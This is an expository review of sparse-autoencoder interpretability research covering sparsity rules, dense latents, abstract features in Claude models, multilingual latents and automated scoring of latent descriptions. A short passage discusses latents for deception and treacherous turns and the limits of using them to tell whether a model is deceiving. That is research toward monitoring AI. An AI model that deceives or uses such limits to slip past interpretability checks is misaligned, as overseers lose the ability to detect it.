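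In dictionaries with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at equal sparsity and about as well as gated encoders. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary width when 128 latents were active, which made it attractive for a dictionary of 16 million latents.

TopK latents also had fewer spurious activations. Gao and colleagues summarised each latent as short token patterns with wildcards, built from up to 16 of its activations, and tested the patterns on other activations. The patterns matched a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. The TopK patterns were only slightly more likely than the ReLU ones to match text on which the latent did not activate. The method can't capture anything subtler than a short phrase, so some of the activations it missed may have been meaningful.

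The main weakness of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of active latents, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal. In the table, TopK drops a sum of 1.5 for token A but keeps one of 0.3 for token B. The dictionaries also adapt to the $k$ used in training, and reconstruction gets worse when many more latents are active than in training. Adding a second reconstruction loss with $4k$ active latents, at an eighth of the weight, fixed this but slightly worsened the results at $k$.

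BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. In the table's batch, with two tokens and $k = 2$, the four largest are 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, so three latents are active on token A and one on token B. A latent's activation on one token therefore depends on the other tokens in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, researchers switch to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch (1.0 in the table's batch), averaged over many batches.

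*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at every $k$ tested. It also reconstructed them better than Google DeepMind's JumpReLU, but preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at $k = 16$. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK for every dictionary in the study.

### JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and penalised the number of active latents itself. With $s_i$ as the latent's encoder sum,

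$$f_i = s_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i > \theta_i], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. In the table, the second latent has a threshold of 0.2, so it stays on at 0.3 on token B. A gated encoder with shared directions computes the same kind of function, but training finds its thresholds in a different way.

The difficulty is learning the thresholds. On any single token, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes the loss. Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on a few more of them:

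$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, s_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

The expectation is the increase in squared error from losing the latent on those tokens, $\lambda$ is the penalty saved, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of sums at the threshold. Training estimates this gradient from tokens whose sums fall in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the remaining error along the latent's direction is 0.3 on these tokens. The expectation is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, which is more than $\lambda$, so training lowers the threshold and uses the latent more often. If the remaining error were 0.05, the expectation would be 0.05 and the threshold would rise. The penalty affects only the thresholds, so it doesn't push the activations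 towards zero as L1 does.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B, at three positions in each of three layers. Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better than gated dictionaries and at least as well as TopK, often slightly better. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 dictionaries without knowing the design, and found the three designs similarly interpretable. The researchers call JumpReLU a mild improvement, which is fair given that they tested one model.

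### Tuning and cost at scale

Larger models did not cause shrinkage, which appears even in a one-layer model. What scale changed was the cost of tuning. With an L1 penalty, researchers learn what L0 a given $\lambda$ produces only by training a dictionary, and a wrong guess about a dictionary with millions of latents is expensive. TopK sets L0 in advance. JumpReLU with the penalty above does not, so its designers also tried a penalty on the distance from a target $L^*$:

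$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert f\rVert_0}{L^*} - 1\right)^2$$

With a target of 50 active latents, the penalty is $\lambda$ when 100 are active, 0.01$\lambda$ when 55 are, and 0.04$\lambda$ when 40 are, so it discourages too few as well as too many. McDougall and colleagues used a rescaled version for Gemma Scope 2 and say it stabilised training around the target.

The rules also differ in how well they suit hardware. TopK has to find the largest of many sums on every token, while JumpReLU handles each latent separately and needs no search. Google's researchers found, however, that an approximate search for TopK worked about as well as an exact one. TopK and BatchTopK also fix the number of active latents in advance, which makes it easier to write code that skips the inactive ones. McDougall and colleagues experimented with BatchTopK for this reason. JumpReLU's starting threshold and window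 width needed little adjustment, and the same values worked from one-layer models up to Gemma 2 9B.

### Dense latents

Dense latents, which fire on over 10% of tokens, are more common with TopK and JumpReLU than with gated encoders. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents in the Gemma 2 9B comparison, but that could still be nearly 80 in a dictionary of 131,000. Eighty dense latents would account for at least eight of the active latents on an average token.

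The case against dense latents is that they are harder to describe and violate the assumption of sparsity. McDougall and colleagues found somewhat lower interpretability scores for frequent latents in Gemma 3 1B. For Gemma Scope 2, they added a second penalty on high-frequency latents. A latent's frequency is the average of its on-off state over a batch, so the approximate gradient used for JumpReLU's thresholds also works for this penalty. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent with a frequency above 10%.

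Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many dense latents represent real signals. They took a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed all the directions spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents had no such effect, and neither did longer training.

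Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. Such pairs are expected if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's activation can't fall below zero, so the dictionary needs one latent for each sign.

Some of the signals are identifiable:

- In early layers, some latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others respond to content words such as nouns and verbs.
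- In the middle layers, some pairs seem to follow the current topic. Amplifying one of them steered the text towards whatever it had responded to earlier in the same passage, but usually not towards what it responded to in other passages.
- Near the output, 21 dense latents at layer 25 raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another pair tracks how uncertain the model's next prediction is, and removing it changes that uncertainty.

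The retraining experiment is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations. It doesn't show that each latent corresponds to a feature, because several latents can span the right directions without any of them matching a signal the model uses. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the unexplained ones may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

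If a signal such as position in the text is always present in a language model, penalizing frequent latents in the dictionary doesn't remove it from the model. If each latent can fire on at most 10% of tokens, the dictionary needs at least ten latents to represent the signal on every token. Otherwise, it leaves some of the signal in the reconstruction error. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that gated dictionaries might already be close to the best reconstruction possible without very frequent latents, so removing such latents from JumpReLU dictionaries could also remove their advantage over gated ones.

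### Choosing L0

In all these comparisons, L0 is a free choice, and the designs are ranked by how well they reconstruct at each value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that a wrong L0 damages the latents. They generated data from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average, and trained BatchTopK dictionaries with one latent per feature. With L0 set to 11, the dictionary recovered every feature. With L0 set to 5, every latent contained parts of other features, positive for features that tended to occur together and negative for those that tended not to. With L0 set to 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

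This resembles hedging, except that too few latents are active, rather than too few being in the dictionary. If only five latents can fire when eleven features are present, each can reduce the error by including a little of the features that usually accompany its own. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. Dictionaries that started with too high an L0 recovered when the researchers lowered it to 11, but those that started too low never fully recovered.

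This finding weakens the evidence for TopK and JumpReLU. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both judged designs largely by reconstruction at equal sparsity, and at a low L0 a dictionary of mixtures can score better on that test than the correct dictionary. The evidence that TopK and JumpReLU learn better directions than L1 depends partly on this test, though their advantage in avoiding shrinkage does not.

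To find a suitable L0 for real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculated the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which should rise when latents share parts of the same features. In the toy data it was lowest at the true L0. They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of over 100 text classification tasks, the latents were also most useful at an L0 of around 200. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in GPT-2 small in 2024. As they raised $k$, the best single latents became better at detecting known properties and then worse, while simple token patterns described the latents less well.

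JumpReLU was less sensitive than BatchTopK to the sparsity setting. In the toy data, a wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 close to 11, and on Gemma 2 2B its latents classified text much better than BatchTopK's when L0 was high. A likely reason is that the best threshold differs between latents. At an L0 of 750, BatchTopK's single threshold seemed too low for some latents and too high for others.

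The similarity measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one, because its minimum is sometimes broad. It also relies on true features being nearly perpendicular, but related features in language models seem to have similar directions. Even so, many public dictionaries may be too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 below 100 is very common, even for large models, and the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for single layers have L0 targets between 10 and 150. Templeton and colleagues reported fewer than 300 active latents for Sonnet and noted that another L1 coefficient might have been better.

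## Abstract features

A better sparsity rule can separate a model's features more cleanly, but it can't add abstract features that the model lacks. Abstraction is easiest to test if we define it by what a latent generalises over. A latent that fires only on a single token doesn't generalise. A more abstract latent fires on the same property in different wordings, languages or scripts, in images as well as text, or in discussions of a thing as well as examples of it. A latent may pass one of these tests but fail another.

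### What the one-layer model offered

Many of the latents that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 respond to a context, meaning a certain kind of text. One fires on DNA sequences written as strings of A, C, G and T. It also fires on the characters "5'-", which often precede such a sequence. By the end of a long sequence, it is the only active latent.

Other latents respond to one token in one context, such as "the" in mathematical prose or an opening bracket in HTML. One of the wider dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. There are also latents for short fixed sequences. One predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", and a series of others reproduces part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a stock phrase in software licences.

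These latents generalise in limited ways. The Arabic-script latent fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, but these languages share an alphabet. Latents for people are also narrow, responding to a name and predicting the words likely to follow it. Earlier work on models of images and text had found neurons for emotions, but Bricken and colleagues saw no clear equivalent.

### Limits of depth and limits of method

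Some of this narrowness comes from having one layer. One can describe every latent in such a model by its effect on the next token. The latent for "the" in mathematics, for example, also fires on "special" and "this", which often come before nouns too. A deeper model can compute something in one layer that only later layers use. It can also gather information from earlier tokens over several rounds of attention, while a one-layer model has only one.

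The method may account for some of the rest, because the pressure for sparsity can give "the" in physics its own latent even if the model represents "the" and physics separately. Bricken and colleagues accepted that the L1 penalty might produce some of the "the" latents, but thought the model itself probably represents some of the combinations because they allow sharper predictions.

Suppose "field" is 4 times as likely after "the" and 10 times as likely in physics texts, compared with a neutral word. Separate features for these two contexts add their effects to the logits, which multiplies the odds, so together they make "field" 40 times as likely. If it is actually 100 times as likely after "the" in physics texts, the model needs a feature for the combination to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. This explains why a model would benefit from such features, but not how many of the hundred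 latents correspond to such a feature.

To separate the model's contribution from the method's, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. The dictionary had many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but they couldn't make sense of the others. Single-token latents can therefore appear without any learned computation, while coherent context latents seem to need a trained model.

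Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared layers within the same model. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. A latent that fires on one token scores 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens scores ln 8, or about 2.1. The average score rose from layer to layer in trained models but not in models with random weights. The method was the same at every layer, so the increase must come from what the trained layers compute. The score is a crude measure of abstraction, though, because a latent that fires on an arbitrary mixture of tokens also scores high.

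### Four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet that were more sophisticated than those in the one-layer model, as they expected to find. One of their best-known examples is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 of the latent's activations by how well the text matched this concept. All the strong activations matched closely, while some weaker ones were on text about other landmarks or similar bridges.

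To test other languages, the researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. This latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary on each sentence.

The Golden Gate latent also fires on pictures of the bridge. Some latents respond to almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that also fired on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate latent then ranked first, followed by two for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. The dictionary was trained only on text, so it couldn't have learned to connect the words with the pictures. Sonnet itself must represent them in similar directions, which is strong evidence that the abstraction comes from the model.

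The code-error latent comes from the smallest of the three dictionaries. It fired when the researchers misspelt the variable "right" as "rihgt" in short Python, C and Scheme programs, but not when the same misspelling appeared in walking directions, so it isn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on a request to repeat a message −1 times. In the training text, it was active on array overflows, false assertions and attempts to add a string to a number. Clamping it changed whether Sonnet predicted an error message. The researchers suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error.

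The addition latent fires on the name of a function that adds numbers, but not on the same name if the function multiplies them. In a harder test, a program defined one function that adds, a second that multiplies, and a third that calls one of the first two. The latent fired on the third function only when it called the adding one. Both versions of the program contained a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so a nearby plus sign can't explain the difference. Telling the two versions apart takes two steps, finding which function the third one calls and then what that function does. This would be difficult with a single round of attention.

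The fourth feature responds to security vulnerabilities, in code and in general discussion. It also fires on images of people bypassing security measures. The researchers found it with a classifier that used latent activations to separate a small set of secure programs from vulnerable ones.

| Latent | Tested with a comparison or ratings | Shown only by example |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | About 1,000 rated activations; one sentence in six languages | Most of the images |
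| Code error | The same typo in three programming languages and in English | Other kinds of error |
| Addition | Programs that differ in which function they call | Firing at the end of any definition of an adding function |
| Security vulnerability | A small set of secure and vulnerable programs | Discussion and images |

### What the examples leave open

Templeton and colleagues found most of these latents by writing prompts about a subject and inspecting which ones fired. This is a good way to show that abstract latents exist, but it can't establish how common they are. The study also sampled latents at random, but it used those samples to measure interpretability, and a latent can be perfectly interpretable without being abstract, such as one that represents a single word.

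Other results in the study suggest that abstraction has limits even in Sonnet. Some latents for Python syntax also activate on related languages such as Java, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. The code-error latent was the only one the researchers had found that clearly spanned very different programming languages. The lack of recall measurements also matters more for an abstract latent, because its concept can appear in more forms.

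Safety-relevant latents need careful interpretation. Sonnet has latents for secrecy, manipulation and treacherous turns, in which someone cooperates until betrayal is to their advantage. Training on large amounts of human writing exposes any model to these subjects, and Templeton and colleagues warn that being able to represent lying is different from lying. When they asked Sonnet about itself, latents for dangerous AI became active, but Sonnet might use the same latents to explain that it is harmless.

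Templeton and colleagues hope that a dictionary trained on text about a danger will also detect the danger when it occurs, as the vulnerability latent seems to do. But if the same latent fires both when a model discusses deception and when it deceives, the latent's activation alone doesn't show which the model is doing.

### Shared computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's smaller commercial model, with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million latents. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced how Haiku arrived at each answer. They identified 27 latents that seemed to represent the meaning independently of language. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified attribution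 graphs. The 27 were already candidates for multilingual latents, so neither the 20 nor the 10 measures how many of Haiku's latents are multilingual.

An intervention gave stronger evidence. When researchers suppressed the latents for "opposite" and activated latents for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Haiku produced a synonym in the language of each question. This worked only when the activations were raised to about four times their normal level, but that threshold was similar in all three languages. English still had a special role, because the shared latents for largeness often had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

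Lindsey and colleagues measured how widespread sharing is by comparing the latents active on paragraphs and on their translations. They divided the number active on both texts by the number active on either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku's shared proportion was more than twice the smaller model's. That comparison covers only two models, whose sizes are not public.

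Lindsey and colleagues found a latent in Haiku that helps add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, a more surprising case of abstraction than the addition latent in Sonnet. It fires on simple sums, but also in tables of astronomical observations and in academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year is 1959 (the year before the first volume) plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this latent with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

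### Measurements across languages and model sizes

Serbian allows a more controlled test of what latents generalise over, because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and a program can convert one into the other exactly. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences to test the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, varying script, wording and language separately. The measure is the same overlap ratio, applied to the latents active on the last token of each sentence. The right-hand column gives the average overlap as a number of shared latents, assuming each text activates 15.

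| Texts compared | Overlap | Shared latents out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in two scripts | 0.73 | 12.7 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 11.6 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 8.4 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 3.5 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, yet the overlap between their latents peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne found the same general pattern in Gemma models with 1 and 12 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B, so multilingual latents do not require a frontier model.

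However, latents shared across languages need not represent abstract concepts. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), some of the most consistently shared latents mark the end of an answer by firing on its final punctuation in four to six languages. Karne's comparison with unrelated sentences should remove most of this effect, since those sentences have endings too.

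Individual latents are also less reliable than the averages suggest. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose descriptions referred to content. These latents failed to fire on the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. They also failed more often on Cyrillic text than on the same words in Latin script. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that latents found to detect toxic text in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Transfer was better and more stable in Qwen3-8B than in a smaller model.

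Showing that a latent does the same job in every language is harder still. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that start a translation, varying the languages of the instruction, the source text and the output. In both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, they found 22 latents that recurred in all four search settings. Only one in each model consistently improved translations when the researchers doubled its activation and made them worse when they set it to zero. In Gemma 2, that latent had both effects in all 23 language combinations tested, including some without English.

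Models don't seem to need English-heavy training to form representations shared across languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), models trained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even when no language dominated.

### An extension of the one-layer findings

Results from Sonnet and Haiku showed abstract features that one layer could not, such as function composition and representations shared between words and images. These results are consistent with the one-layer study, in which Bricken and colleagues described what a shallow model contains and did not claim that deeper models would contain nothing else. The results would have contradicted that study only if the token-level latents had disappeared in the larger models.

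Those latents still appear in Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues gave it a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked how he feels. Excluding latents that respond to the start of any text, the three most active were one for wanting solitude, one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone". The solitude latent and a latent for sadness had the greatest effect on the answer "sad".

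## Scoring latents with language models

Millions of latents are too many to describe by hand. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of each latent from examples, and a second step tests how well the description predicts when the latent fires.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues still trusted human judgment more than any automatic score. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to represent a single concept if one reads only their top examples, so Jermyn rated text from up to 11 evenly spaced bands of activation strength, for a total of 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons. The researchers considered a rating above 8 quite interpretable. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A rating of 0 meant that Jermyn could not guess what the neuron represented. Rating by hand was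 too slow for thousands of latents, so the researchers repeated the comparison with Claude.

### The one-layer procedure

The automatic version had three steps:

1. Claude read examples of tokens on which a latent fires and wrote a description.
2. Using only the description, Claude predicted the latent's activation on every token of 60 unseen excerpts. Each excerpt had nine tokens, which gave 540 predictions.
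3. The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Spearman correlation compares the order of two lists and ignores the sizes of the numbers. For $n$ values without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a token's two ranks. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 1, 4 and 9, and Claude predicts 0, 3, 2 and 10. The two middle tokens are in the wrong order, so $\sum d^2$ is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Predicting 10 instead of 9 costs nothing. If Claude predicted the same value everywhere, usually zero, the correlation was undefined and the researchers counted it as zero.

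The choice of excerpts affects what the score measures. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the method for neurons, used a mixture of top-activating examples and random text. A sparse latent is inactive on almost all random text, so this mixture mostly tests whether Claude can tell a strong activation from none. Bricken and colleagues instead drew half of the excerpts from across the latent's range of activation strengths and corrected for the imbalance this created. Claude predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons.

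In a further check, Claude received the same descriptions and a list of tokens, half from those the latent promotes most and half random, and judged which ones the latent should make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The descriptions came only from text on which the latents fire, so this is separate evidence that they also fit the latents' effect on the model's output.

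Bricken and colleagues also considered a more ambitious test, which would replace all the activations with ones predicted from descriptions and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This would show how much of the layer people can explain in words. But a proper test would need many texts, and with 100,000 latents, a single text of 4,096 tokens requires about 410 million predictions, which they estimated would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

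### Cheaper tests for larger dictionaries

For some latents in the one-layer model, the researchers could avoid language models altogether. Arabic script has a known set of characters, so a short program can check whether a latent for it fires in the right places. No such list exists for errors in code or for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus rate text on which a Sonnet latent fires, using this scale:

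| Rating | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the activating token |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" used a language model to rate latents chosen for their simple descriptions, so the ratings don't represent the whole dictionary. To compare Sonnet's latents with neurons, it used the same procedure as the earlier study of a one-layer model.

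Asking language models yes-or-no questions made it affordable to test many more latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) released an open pipeline with five scoring methods that cost less than predicting every activation. In detection, a language model reads a description and an excerpt and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

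*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used this pipeline to describe and score 540 latents for about $50 ($45 of it for scoring), or about 9 cents per latent. At this rate, 100,000 latents would cost about $9,000, and the 12 million living latents in the widest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $1.1 million. The cost is lower than the 2023 estimate because detection tests each latent on a small set of excerpts, whereas that estimate was for predicting every latent on every token of a text.

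McDougall and colleagues used a similar classification test for Gemma Scope 2. The model that writes the description also receives excerpts on which the latent does not fire, which should help it rule out descriptions that are too general. Dictionary width and the number of active latents had little effect on the scores in Gemma 3 1B, whereas wider dictionaries scored better in SAEBench.

### Descriptions that are too broad

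Testing a description instead of a latent swaps the roles of precision and recall. Recall becomes the share of the latent's activations that the description covers, and precision becomes the share of cases matching the description in which the latent fires. Gao and colleagues warn that automatic scores can depend much more on recall than on precision. In their example, taken from the study by Bills and colleagues, a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" still gets a high score.

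Some invented but plausible numbers show how this happens. Suppose "stop" occurs 200 times in a million tokens, and 10 of those follow "don't" or "can't". The test uses 50 excerpts on which the unit fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't, each 30 tokens long. The random excerpts total 1,500 tokens, so "stop" appears in them only about 0.3 times on average.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Expected test accuracy |
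|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any "stop" | 100% | 5% | About 99.7% |

The second description is wrong about 19 out of 20 occurrences of "stop", but the test rarely includes those occurrences. Sparser latents make this worse. If a wider dictionary has a latent that fires on only one of the 200 occurrences, the precision of "any stop" falls to 0.5% while its test accuracy stays at about 99.7%. Part of the improvement in description scores with width could therefore come from an easier test.

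The scale used for Sonnet has the same weakness. Claude 3 Opus rated only text on which the latent fires, and "stop" cleanly identifies all of that text. A better test would take the non-firing excerpts from text that fits the description. If all 50 contained "stop", the broad description would be wrong on all of them and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

Gao and colleagues found precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4, so they used the same token patterns they used to compare TopK with ReLU. To build a pattern, a program finds the shortest ending of an activating excerpt that still produces at least half of the original activation, then tests which tokens it can replace with a filler. Checking a pattern against a lot of text takes very little compute. One latent's patterns had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%, while another's had 6% and 5%. Because the patterns miss anything subtler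 than a short phrase, they can't replace descriptions of abstract latents.

### Models with random weights

A useful score should be lower for a model that has learned nothing, as it was for the one-layer model with shuffled weights. Heap and colleagues repeated this comparison on the Pythia models. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance and trained new dictionaries. They then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to describe 100 latents from each dictionary and to run the fuzzing test on those descriptions.

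In the smallest models, the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones, as in the one-layer study. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters the scores overlapped. Heap and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 latents per residual stream dimension, so larger models had larger dictionaries. They suspect that scores rise with model size because the latents in these larger dictionaries are more specific.

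In another control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, so the same word no longer had a consistent vector. Scores fell to near chance, which suggests that the random models retain information about token identity. A network with random weights still responds similarly to the same token each time, so a description such as "fires on the word 'file'" can be accurate and easy to test. Most latents in the random models were of this kind, and the average score does not give more weight to the more varied latents in a trained model's later layers.

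Random models do much worse when the test requires information that the network must compute. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues used latents from a transformer trained on chess moves to work out the position on the board. Dictionaries for the trained model scored up to 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for a random model of the same design. At an early layer, where the model had little information about the board, the latents still scored 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. Leaving out those squares reduced the score to 0.01.

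Chess, unlike language, provides a complete record of what is true at every move. Heap and colleagues also point out that individual words and topics are naturally rare in text, so a dictionary can find sparse, nameable patterns in language even if the model contributes little to them.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but restricted what the dictionary could learn. They compared fully trained dictionaries with three alternatives:

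- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that detect each latent stay random, and training sets only its threshold and its decoder direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

Korznikov and colleagues tested 200 latents from each dictionary. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 top examples, then used it to classify 50 excerpts on which the latent fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a probing test, where a single latent had to classify text by properties such as language or profession, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing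 result partly to the number of latents, because among tens of thousands, a few will match almost any property by chance.

The 0.87 can't apply to all three alternatives. Only about 30% of the latents in one frozen-encoder dictionary scored above 0.7, so its average could be at most about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. The soft-frozen version of the same design scored 0.88, and its directions are less random than the name suggests. At the limit, each one has the form

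$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and training can choose $u$ freely among the directions perpendicular to it. Since $r$ is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, $d$ can still reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Shi and colleagues also point out that each alternative still trains other parts of the dictionary. This matters a great deal for a frozen decoder, because the encoder alone determines when a latent fires, and the description test measures only firing. Chanin (2026) showed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary, so that each latent had another latent's direction. The average description score was 0.790 both before and after. With random weights throughout and a threshold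 that kept L0 the same, the score fell to 0.694.

The frozen-decoder results therefore provide little evidence about whether the trained encoder has learned anything. But they show that a good description score does not validate a latent's direction, which researchers use to compare latents and intervene on the model.

A circuit-level test does distinguish learned directions from random ones, at least in one setting. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They tried to change what the model represented about the names by swapping a few latents, and compared this with replacing the whole activation with one from a different sentence. Dictionaries trained on such sentences did much better than versions with frozen random decoders.

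However, dictionaries trained on general web text did only about as well as the frozen ones, and edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a clear effect. Most large dictionaries are also trained on general text, so the circuit-level result supports the method less than it first appears to. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their dictionaries extensively, though, and better ones might pass.

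### Noise in the scores

Chanin also examined how far researchers can trust differences between scores. Chanin ran six of the SAEBench quality tests five times each, with different random seeds, on a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 latents. The last column of the table gives the smallest score difference between two dictionaries that would be reliable if each were scored once.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
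|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Best single latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Best single latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Removing a false association, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |

The threshold for a difference between two scores is about 3.93 times the standard deviation of one score. This is because the difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of one score, and the 95% cutoff is 2.78 standard deviations when the standard deviation is estimated from five runs.

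Scoring fewer latents makes the results noisier. When Chanin scored 200 latents instead of 1,000, the standard deviation for the unaltered dictionary was 0.010. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 latents and ran the description test only once for each dictionary. If their scores were similarly noisy, a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Their experiment shows that restricted dictionaries come close to trained ones on this test, but not whether the trained ones are slightly better.

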